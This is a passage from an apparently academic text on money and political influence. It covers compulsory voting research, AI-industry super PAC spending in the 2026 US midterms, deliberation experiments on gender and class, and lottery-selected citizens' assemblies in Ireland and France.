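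Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016), in *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?*, compared Vaud, where voting was compulsory, with cantons where it was voluntary. They used 21 referendums on which the Social Democrats and the centre-right Free Democrats took opposite sides. Compulsory voting raised turnout in Vaud by 33 points, to 83 percent. As a share of all eligible voters, support for the left's position rose by 23 points and support for the right's by 10, so about seven in ten of the additional votes went to the left.

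The Free Democrats, not the left, passed the law, partly to give French-speaking Switzerland more weight in national votes. The Social Democrats opposed it, partly because they feared that the fine would anger their own supporters. Nearly universal turnout among men (Swiss women could not yet vote in federal referendums) made the contests closer, but the left's position still won an average of only 42 percent of the votes cast in Vaud, up from an estimated 23 percent. Vaud was also only one canton, so it could seldom decide a national result.

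Austria is the main counterexample. Its nine states introduced and abolished compulsory voting at different times after the Second World War, so Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi could compare them. The laws raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, but the researchers found no change in election results or in the amount or type of government spending. *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016), an article on the World Economic Forum's site, explains that such a result is possible because the people whom these laws bring to the polls may want the same things as people who vote anyway.

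In Austria, turnout was already high, the fines were small and seldom enforced, and the new voters had little interest in politics and weak party loyalties. In Vaud and Australia, many more people began voting, and most of them were probably poorer than existing voters. In Brazil and the American South, the new voters also wanted specific things that a state government could provide quickly, such as clinics or schools. New voters seem to change policy when their needs differ from those of existing voters, which suggests that existing voters' wishes had been counting for more.

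Both lines of research depend on what voters learn without trying. A woman who can't read knows how long she waited at the clinic, and an advertisement is unlikely to persuade her otherwise. She may know nothing about a candidate in a primary or a clause in a tax bill, so money can have more influence there. By the same reasoning, laws that bring uninterested people to the polls might make advertising more valuable, but the Austrian study did not test this.

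Gains from compulsory voting also last only as long as the rule does. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) tracks turnout in Vaud up to 1970. Turnout fell back quickly once the canton stopped collecting fines, even though it had done so for more than twenty years.

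## Money and public opinion in American AI policy, 2025 to 2026

The studies in earlier sections mostly compare people near the 90th percentile of income with everyone else, and the two groups usually agree. The contrast is clearer in American AI policy, where some of the country's richest investors wanted lighter rules than most of the public did. These investors had to report much of their political spending to the government.

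Public opinion leaned heavily toward caution about AI. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In NBC's exit poll at the November midterms, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

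### Two networks with AI money

Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits can also spend on politics without having to name their donors, so a donor who wants privacy can give to one of these instead.

The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how it copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its opponents and help friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future wants one set of federal AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Tech Influence Watch, a project that tracks election filings, reports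 on its page *Leading the Future* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. These donations make up nearly all of the $75.1 million that the lead committee raised.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. It also has a committee for each party. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, on condition that none of it went to elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised. The condition may matter less than it seems, because one donor's money for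 educating the public can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and Tech Influence Watch's *Public First* lists four Anthropic employees who gave between $250,000 and $1 million each.

Mancur Olson's theory of organisation helps explain why both sides depend on AI fortunes. A few companies and investors have billions of dollars at stake in AI rules, while an ordinary citizen who wants stricter ones has little reason to pay for a campaign. Motives are harder to establish. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, but some critics suspect it of wanting rules that suit its business, and either motive would lead to the same donations.

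This leaves the public in a weak position even when it has a rich ally. Voters who want stricter rules have a well-funded network on their side because some people who made money from AI happen to agree with them. If those donors changed their minds, the network would lose most of its money, even if voters still wanted stricter rules. In Brian Barry's terms, these voters have luck rather than power. The donors also choose which kind of regulation to promote.

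### What the networks spent

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars. The filings in this table run to late November or the start of December 2026.

| | Larger published figure | Figure from filings |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, raised | more than $140 million | $80.8 million |
| Leading the Future, spent | at least $54 million | $37.3 million |
| Public First, spent | more than $63 million | $26.4 million |

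The network itself announced the $140 million total in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An earlier announced total of $125 million, which NOTUS (2026) reported, included nonprofit groups whose income does not appear in FEC filings. The $140 million may also include pledges. Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million donation.

The filing figures for spending cover only independent expenditures, which are payments for advertising and other messages that support or oppose a named federal candidate. They leave out spending on staff, general advertising about AI, and state elections, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. They also leave out transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to one supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian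 running for the House of Representatives. These items explain part of the difference, but no public record accounts for all of it.

Public First's $26.4 million is the sum of the totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and its $63 million is the group's own figure. Leading the Future spent more on federal candidates according to the filings, but Public First did according to the larger figures. The claim that industry opponents of regulation simply outspent the other side is therefore doubtful.

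The filings don't always show where the money ended up either. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the watchdog Campaign Legal Center announced an FEC complaint alleging that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission paid for services through shell companies to hide what they were buying.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a member of the state assembly and an author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million to support him, more than half of the network's reported spending on federal candidates. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

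Leading the Future's allies could count this as a victory, but it is hard to say how much their money achieved. Public First put almost twice as much money behind Bores as Think Big spent against him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and that the attack helped his campaign. Before the vote, each network had a poll that suggested its own advertising was working. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation.

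The spending may have had more effect on other politicians. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could draw $8 million in attack ads. But they could also expect a rich ally, since Manny Rutinel and Wiener, the main authors of the Colorado and California AI laws, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

The race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman backed out of his second donation after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, and the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the network's donors, said he would not give again. Company staff can evidently pressure a donor in ways that ordinary voters can't.

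### Who won in November

The networks did much better at picking winners than Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla and the election's largest donor. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) gives a higher total than the $445 million other outlets reported in early November because it uses filings from after the election.

| | Spending or donations | Candidates backed | Won |
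|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Elon Musk | $486 million | 40 | 2 |

Musk's row includes only candidates he backed with at least $100,000. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. The Democrats won one of them, the Mississippi Senate race, according to World Journal's Chinese-language article *川普超級政治行動委員會期中選舉幾掏空資金 共和黨仍敗*, so the network's candidate, Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost. The network's total could therefore be at most 42.

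These win rates are weak evidence of what the money did. A donor with no influence who backed 40 candidates certain to win and eight with an even chance would expect 44 winners out of 48, slightly better than Leading the Future managed. Its choices were similar. Sledge found that up to late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most had gone to primaries, and most of the rest to safe seats.

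Musk did the reverse, backing Republicans in difficult races in a year when Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats. He spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who received just under 43 percent of the vote. Two of Musk's 40 candidates won, and they had received $640,000 between them from his super PAC. His spending evidently could not overcome the national swing, although nobody knows how much worse the candidates would have done without it. Musk said after the election that he would probably spend less if he could do it again.

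Leading the Future's biggest gamble in a close general election was the $5.2 million its committees spent supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Earlier reports give $4.1 million or $4.8 million, probably because some filings came later. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. About half of the money came from Building the Future, a committee that began advertising only in mid-October, when the seat already looked at risk. Donors often send money to candidates who are in trouble, so her loss doesn't show that the money hurt her.

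Donors have better odds in primaries. In *Election results*, White tallied the election-night record of crypto and AI super PACs and found that their spending in primaries had achieved its aim in 80 of 88 seats. Many of the winners would have won anyway, but the result fits the experiments in the previous section, in which campaigning worked better in primaries. The AI networks also seem to think that primaries give them better odds.

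The ads often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, another ad called the Republican Chris Gober, whom American Mission supported, a "MAGA warrior". A network can gain a grateful member of Congress this way without persuading any voters that AI needs lighter rules. Election results therefore don't show whether voters accepted the donors' views on AI, since the ads seldom promoted those views.

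Candidates do not always adopt their backers' positions. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had paid for advertising to support him, and McAdams has called for federal "guardrails".

### What Congress and the White House did

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), though several bills would have let the government block dangerous models. Leading the Future had not obtained the federal rules it wanted either, and state laws such as New York's were still in place.

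Companies had a more direct role in White House actions. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to voluntary commitments with the Trump administration. Reuters reported in December that they were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditing is closer to what the public wants than no auditing. But the companies could negotiate the terms or refuse them, while voters had no say in the terms or in the decision to make them voluntary.

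Companies could have gained this access without campaign money, because a government that wants to know what a new model can do needs the cooperation of the company that built it. Charles Lindblom similarly argued that governments need the cooperation of investors. SpaceX, for example, was one of the six even though nearly all of Musk's candidates lost.

### Money, backlash or indifference

One explanation for the lack of a law is that money blocked what the public wanted. This is plausible because, under American procedure, opponents of a bill need far fewer allies than its supporters do. A bill must pass the House, usually win 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature or a large majority to override a veto. Sledge made this point in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), suggesting that the networks backed people in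 safe seats to gain "a few friends in Congress" who could stop regulation. If members avoid the subject for fear of an expensive primary, the record would not show it, which is the difficulty that Bachrach and Baratz raised about agenda setting.

The lack of a law is weak evidence for this, however. Gilens's data showed that even very popular proposals often fail. The Congress that had failed to act by December was elected in 2024. The members whom the networks helped to elect take office in January 2027, so their votes cannot explain the lack of a law. Threats against sitting members could explain it, but nobody has shown that a threat changed a vote.

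Many Democrats drew the opposite lesson, that voters punished candidates with ties to AI money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "just kryptonite for a campaign". Graham's defeat and Musk's losses fit this account. But most of the biggest donors backed Republicans, and Republicans lost across the country for other reasons. The Straits Times' *US midterms* lists the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. Democrats with support from Leading the Future, such as McAdams and Jared Moskowitz in Florida, won. If voters had punished AI money itself, these candidates should have suffered too. Nobody seems to have compared their results with those of similar Democrats who had no such support, which would be a fair test.

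Another possibility is that voters want stricter rules but care more about other things. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Exit polling appears to contradict this, since 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The difference may come from the questions, because people asked about a single issue will often agree that it matters even if they would not have chosen it from a list. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people connect with their electricity bills and neighbourhoods.

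Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, by Stan's count. This suggests that public opinion on AI has more effect when voters decide directly, though the comparison is imperfect because a local vote on a building is much simpler than a federal law on frontier models.

AI's low priority and the difficulty of passing laws are enough to explain why Congress did nothing, though money may have added to both. The next Congress will provide better evidence of money's effect. If members whom Leading the Future supported vote against AI bills more often than similar members of their party, that would suggest influence, although the network may have chosen people who already agreed with it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

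## Experiments on who sways a group discussion

Campaign money buys advertising, and the word "donors" in an email can help people get a meeting with a senior official. Neither helps much in a discussion where people have to persuade each other with reasons, so some theorists hope deliberation could limit what wealth can buy. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion in which people yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to get closer to that ideal. In these polls, a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts. Then they answer the questionnaire again, in private.

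In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) objected that an equal right to speak does not make people equal in a discussion. People with low status outside the room will say less inside it, and others will pay less attention when they do speak. Better arguments won't help them if nobody weighs what they say. In her words, "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason" (quoted in Gerber 2014, *Equal Partners in Dialogue?*). Sanders reviewed studies of juries and concluded that an argument tends to prevail when it has a "talkative promoter".

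The objection also applies to what counts as a good argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites scholars who think that people used to "rational" debate are often whiter, better educated and better off than others. If so, a group that follows what it considers the best arguments could still favour the people who learned to argue that way. Lupia and Norton (2017) similarly argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that language can give some people more power than others even when procedures look equal.

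### Three measures of influence

Researchers have measured influence in a discussion by each member's share of the speech, by perceived influence (whom the members call influential), and by whose prior opinion the group moves towards. For example, five residents discussing how much their town should spend on a bus line could each privately write down a figure before and after, then name the most influential of the other four. These measures can give different results.

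| | Share of speech | Votes as most influential | Figure before | Figure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 40% | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Teacher | 25% | 3 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Shopkeeper | 15% | 0 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Clerk | 10% | 0 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Cleaner | 10% | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The lawyer talked most and the teacher won the most votes, but the average rose from $50,000 to $60,000, towards the cleaner's figure and away from theirs. Perhaps the cleaner mentioned that the last bus leaves before the hospital's evening shift ends, and the teacher got the credit for repeating it.

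A shift in the other members' figures doesn't prove that the cleaner influenced them either. If the briefing material showed that far more people would ride the bus than anyone had expected, the other four might have raised their figures even without the cleaner in the room. In Brian Barry's terms, the cleaner would then have been lucky rather than powerful.

### Mock juries

In the 1950s, the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues had people from real jury pools listen to a recorded trial and agree on a verdict. According to Cornwell and Hans in *Representation through Participation*, research from that period showed that upper-class men took part more than women and lower-class men. When the researchers asked who had helped the group most, jurors with higher-ranking occupations also got more votes, so perceived influence followed the same pattern as participation.

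Strodtbeck could not assign occupations at random, and in a civil case a business owner may have known more than a labourer about contracts or damages, which would be a fair reason to listen. Later findings were less consistent. *Jury Research in America* mentions conflicting reports on men's and women's participation when researchers tried to repeat the result with a criminal case. Dow, in a dissertation on jurors, concluded that some findings about small groups do not apply to juries, perhaps because a jury gives all its members equal standing. Cornwell and Hans note that researchers have seldom studied the question with actual jurors.

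### Women, men and the voting rule

*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports a much better-controlled experiment on gender. It put 470 people into 94 groups of five, and randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Each group had to choose the fairest way to share out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. It could let members keep what they earned, guarantee everyone a minimum or split everything equally. The discussions had no moderator and lasted about 25 minutes on average.

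With equal participation, each person would speak for 20 percent of the time. The table gives the average share per person.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

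Under majority rule, the gap in speaking time between men and women closed only when four of the five members were women. Under unanimity, the gap was small enough to be chance when there were one or two women, but it grew as women became the majority. Karpowitz and colleagues had predicted most of this pattern, because a group that needs every vote has to hear from whoever is outnumbered, whether that is a woman or a man. In a 25-minute discussion, a lone woman spoke for about four and a half minutes under unanimity, compared with just over three under majority rule, and a lone man spoke for about seven minutes, compared with four and a half.

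Their prediction failed for groups with three women under majority rule, where the gap should have been closing but was 9 points. Each combination of rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups, so a single row of the table is not very reliable. The opposite trends under the two rules are stronger evidence, and they remained when the researchers controlled for members' views on equality and redistribution.

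Speaking more also made people seem more influential. The researchers estimated that someone who spoke for 30 percent of the time instead of 20 would get about 80 percent more votes as the most influential member. When women were in the minority, a woman won or tied this vote in 25 percent of groups under unanimity but 13 percent under majority rule. When women were in the majority, a woman did so in 53 percent of groups under unanimity and 73 percent under majority rule.

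Among men and women who spoke the same amount, the difference in votes was small and could have been chance, which suggests that women's main problem was getting and keeping the floor. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found one reason in the same recordings. Under majority rule, when a group had few women, interruptions of women were more often negative than positive, and afterwards both the women and others rated the women's influence lower.

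This supports Sanders on the main point, since everyone had the same right to speak but used it unequally. But the gap depended on a rule that organisers can choose, so it was avoidable. The researchers chose not to examine whose preferences won, so the experiment cannot show whether talkative men moved the groups' decisions towards their own views.

### Class and skill at EuroPolis

EuroPolis was a deliberative poll that brought 348 people from all 27 EU countries to Brussels for three days in May 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change. They talked in 25 groups with interpreters and trained moderators. Gerber analysed the immigration discussions of 13 groups.

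Participation was unequal even with moderators. In about an hour and a half, one person spoke for more than 26 minutes, while 11 people said nothing. Women spoke for roughly half as long as comparable men. Leaving out the silent participants narrowed this gap but did not close it. Working-class people made about 23 percent fewer speeches, though this estimate is uncertain.

Gerber also counted how many other members responded civilly to each speaker. The number was about 39 percent lower for working-class speakers than for others. She found no clear shortfall for women, except in the groups that mixed the most nationalities. Responses went mostly to people who spoke often, which fits Sanders's remark about talkative promoters. In most groups, working-class members also responded more to middle- and upper-class speakers than to each other, so the shortfall did not come only from better-off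 members ignoring them.

Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, coded 944 speeches from these groups for quality, using six standards that included well-developed reasons, respect for others' arguments and appeals to the common good. About one person in ten met all six. Men and women did equally well. Working-class people did worse on average, but only because of those from southern, central and eastern Europe; working-class western Europeans did about as well as other western Europeans. None of the working-class participants from central and eastern Europe gave a sophisticated justification.

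It isn't clear why. They may have argued differently, or they may have been new to debates about the EU, which their countries had joined only recently. The second explanation is more hopeful, because the gap would then shrink with practice.

The results on opinion change look better for Fishkin's side. In groups where people justified their views well, members changed their minds more. The most skilled speakers changed their opinions as much as everyone else, and their starting opinions did not predict where the others ended up. With only 13 groups, though, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect.

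*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, and finds that how argument quality is associated with those changes depends on how a good argument is defined. This matters for Sanders's objection, because a definition that rewards elaborate reasoning would have given the working-class eastern Europeans at EuroPolis almost no credit.

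### Whose opinion the group moves towards

Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested for domination on a much larger scale. They combined data from 21 deliberative polls, in which 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups. Most of the polls were in the United States and Britain, with others in China, Australia, Bulgaria and the EU. Since each group discussed several issues, they had 2,601 cases.

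They defined domination as a shift in the group's average opinion towards the view its advantaged members held at the start. The advantaged were men, people with above-median education, people with above-median income, or people with all three advantages. In the bus example, suppose the lawyer and the teacher have above-median incomes. Their average figure at the start was $30,000, and the group moved away from it, from $50,000 to $60,000.

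Groups moved towards the views of their advantaged members in only 45 to 48 percent of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance. The average movement was tiny on a 100-point scale.

| Advantaged members | Average movement towards their starting view |
|---|---|
| Men | +0.8 points |
| Better educated | −1.3 points |
| Higher income | less than 0.05 points |
| All three | −1.5 points |

The average answer changed by about 20 points. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and for each advantage considered separately, the advantaged moved slightly further.

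This is the best evidence against Sanders's prediction, and it is consistent with the unequal speech at EuroPolis. Gerber and colleagues report that Fishkin, Luskin and Alice Siu also examined that event and found no sign of opinions shifting towards those of men or the upper class. So some people can talk much more than others without winning them over.

The result is less decisive for income than it looks, because richer and poorer people usually start out with similar views. If each made up half of a group, they began 4 points apart, and the group settled on a view that gave the richer half twice the weight of the poorer half, the average would move by only about 0.7 points. The groups in these polls didn't reach full agreement, so the same inequality would have moved the average even less. The study makes it very unlikely that better-off members routinely got their way, but they could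 still have had a mild advantage on the few issues that divide rich and poor.

Fishkin invented the method he helped to test, though the researchers have made their data public. The test also applies only to discussions that resemble a deliberative poll, in which participants don't have to reach a joint decision.

### What the rules of discussion change

Deliberative polls differ from a jury or a council in several ways. Organisers draw a random sample of people, assign them to groups at random, provide briefing material and experts, discourage shows of hands and collect opinions privately. Luskin and colleagues think these features explain why they found so little domination, but they did not vary them one at a time, so the effect of the briefing material alone is unknown.

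Friedman and Shaver's *The Effect on Jury Deliberations and Decisions in Mock Criminal Cases* compared mock juries of six and twelve, some of which had to reach a unanimous verdict. Jurors took part least in juries of twelve that did not need unanimity, but neither size nor rule had an observable effect on the conviction rate. This suggests that a rule can change who speaks without changing what the group decides. Size affects participation partly because members of larger groups have less time to speak. An equal share of a 90-minute discussion is 18 minutes in a group of five but about six minutes in a group of 14.

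Moderators are often the main safeguard organisers offer, but none of the studies above compared groups with and without them. EuroPolis shows that trained moderators don't guarantee equal participation, and Gerber notes that how much they intervened varied from group to group. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators usually try to get different views aired rather than equalise speaking time. Gerber also cites face-to-face events in Denmark and Finland where participation was unequal, and two online deliberative polls in the United States where it was not. Being less visible online may help people who would otherwise hold back, but the events differed in too many other ways to be sure.

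A moderator can also sway the group. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu studied a 2004 national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which organisers had assigned discussion leaders at random. The leaders strongly influenced the priorities their groups reported.

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions, and the model drafted statements that the group might accept. The members ranked and criticised the drafts, and the model revised them. Members preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators more often than not. Nobody can talk over anyone else in this process, but the members depend on the model to give their written views fair weight, and they would find it hard to notice if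 it did not. Tessler and colleagues checked this and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

### Why gender is a poor guide to wealth

The strongest experimental results concern gender, and there are reasons to doubt that they apply to wealth. Members of a group can usually tell who is a woman, but they may have to guess who is rich from accent, clothes or occupation. In EuroPolis, class also seemed to work differently from gender. Women spoke much less than men but argued as well and generally got their share of responses. Working-class participants from the poorer parts of Europe argued less elaborately, and working-class speakers in general got fewer responses. A rule that gets quiet people to speak might do little for people whom others discount because of how they speak.

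Organisers can put four women and one man in a group, but they have little control over the number of very rich people, because a random sample will contain almost none. If requiring unanimity helps anyone who is outnumbered, it would give a lone millionaire more time to speak, as it did for the lone man. This is only a guess, since Karpowitz and colleagues did not vary wealth and recruited only white, non-Hispanic participants.

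Relationships outside the room also affect who sways a discussion. The participants in these experiments were mostly strangers who would not meet again. In a town meeting, some residents may work for a factory owner or rent from her, and everyone may know that she could move the factory elsewhere. They might defer to her even if she hardly spoke, because the town depends on her decisions. Charles Lindblom gave this reason for what he called the privileged position of business. Private questionnaires would protect her employees from reprisals, but she could still move the factory.

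Wealthy people also have less need to win a discussion in person, since they can pay for the research that a briefing cites or shape opinion beforehand. Neither the three measures nor an opinion survey would detect this.

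## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations by AI companies

A deliberative poll starts with a random sample, but most people invited to this kind of event decline or never reply. Citizens' assemblies take up more of their members' time, often several weekends over some months. Their organisers therefore usually run two lotteries, one to decide who gets a letter and another to pick members from the people who said yes.

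### From the letter to the panel

Six committees of the British House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered for 110 places. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and her colleagues reported that 63 percent of the volunteers had the highest level of educational qualification, compared with 27 percent of the population. They also reported that people usually accept 2 to 5 percent of invitations to such assemblies.

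Suppose a city writes to 10,000 residents to fill 40 seats, and graduates are three times as likely to volunteer as other people.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteered | 180 (6%) | 140 (2%) |
| Seats under a quota | 12 | 28 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 6.7% | 20% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A simple random draw from the volunteers would give graduates 22 or 23 of the 40 seats, although they are only 30 percent of residents. A quota reduces this to 12 by giving each non-graduate volunteer three times a graduate volunteer's chance of selection, which exactly offsets non-graduates' lower rate of volunteering.

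The quota can't correct a difference that nobody measures. Suppose 700 of the non-graduates follow politics closely and 11 percent of them volunteer, while only 1 percent of the other 6,300 do. The volunteers then include 77 people who follow politics closely and 63 who don't. Those who do would take about 15 of the 28 seats, though they make up a tenth of non-graduates. Quotas can also miss combinations of characteristics. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that the right numbers of women and of young people don't guarantee the right number of young women. A panel of 20 young men and 20 older women would meet quotas of 20 women and 20 young people without including any young women.

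Many different panels can meet the same quotas, so organisers also need a fair way to choose among them. The software they used before 2021 filled seats one at a time and did not guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of selection. Flanigan and her colleagues' algorithm instead assigns probabilities to whole panels, so that volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow.

For example, suppose six people volunteer for two seats, which must go to one woman and one man, one young and one older. The volunteers are two young women, two older men, one older woman and one young man. Five pairs meet the quotas. Four combine a young woman with an older man, and the fifth combines the older woman with the young man. If the organisers gave each pair an equal chance, the young women and older men would each have a 40 percent chance of a seat, and the other two volunteers would each have 20 percent.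 If they gave the fifth pair a one-third chance and the other four one-sixth each, every volunteer would have a one-third chance.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) objects that equal chances don't settle which panels can occur. In the example, the organisers could also give one-third to the fifth pair and one-third to each of two pairs that share no members. Everyone's chance would still be one-third, but the remaining pairs could never be chosen, only because of a detail of the software. The paper's own algorithm spreads the probability as evenly as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. If equal chances aren't also required, this is equivalent to drawing people at random repeatedly until a draw meets the quotas. That is easy to explain to the public, but in the example it brings back the unequal chances of 40 and 20 percent.

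Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose the city's panel needs six people who are unconcerned about climate change, and only 10 of the 320 volunteers say they are. Each of the 10 has a 60 percent chance of being selected, and everyone else has an 11 percent chance. A worried volunteer who claims to be unconcerned raises their chance to about 55 percent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that the 2021 method is especially vulnerable to such lying, because it raises low chances without regard to high ones.

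Even a perfect lottery gives people only an equal chance of influence. The 9,960 invited residents who don't get a seat don't gain any influence, and neither do those who were never invited. How much influence the 40 members gain depends on who sets their question and what happens to their answer.

### Ireland

Ireland has the best-known successes. Its Convention on the Constitution, which ran from 2012 to 2014, had 66 residents picked by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79 percent of its members backed same-sex marriage, and in 2015 voters approved it by 62 percent to 38. A later Citizens' Assembly, with 99 residents and a judge as chair, voted 64 percent in favour of allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In 2018, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

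*Maximally Random Sortition* credits these bodies with both constitutional changes, and *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* credits the Citizens' Assembly with the legalisation of abortion. The evidence of influence is weaker for marriage, because polls showed a clear majority in favour before the Convention met. In the terms of earlier sections, its members had congruence with the outcome but perhaps little influence on it. The abortion vote is better evidence, because many observers had expected the assembly to propose a narrower change than it did. A parliamentary committee then studied its report and endorsed abortion on request up to 12 weeks, a position few leading politicians had held in public.

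Parliament set nearly all the topics, though, and the government decided which recommendations went to a vote. The Convention also wanted to lower the voting age, and the government promised a referendum on this but then dropped it. It did hold one on lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, which the Convention had narrowly supported, but only 27 percent of voters approved.

Ministers also wrote the wording put to voters. In 2021, an assembly on gender equality asked for a constitutional clause obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead proposed a clause saying the state would "strive" to support it, which 74 percent of voters rejected in March 2024. The assembly's own wording was never on the ballot, so nobody knows whether it would have passed.

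### France and East Belgium

President Emmanuel Macron created the French Citizens' Convention for Climate after a fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests. He asked 150 people chosen by lottery how to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". They produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4 percent levy on large dividends.

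The rest went through ministries and parliament, which weakened many of them. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the final ban covered three routes. In March 2021, the French environmental news site Reporterre counted 15 of the 149 proposals as adopted intact, 55 as adopted in a weaker or altered form, and 79 as rejected. Ministers gave higher adoption figures, partly because they counted the weakened proposals. The members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

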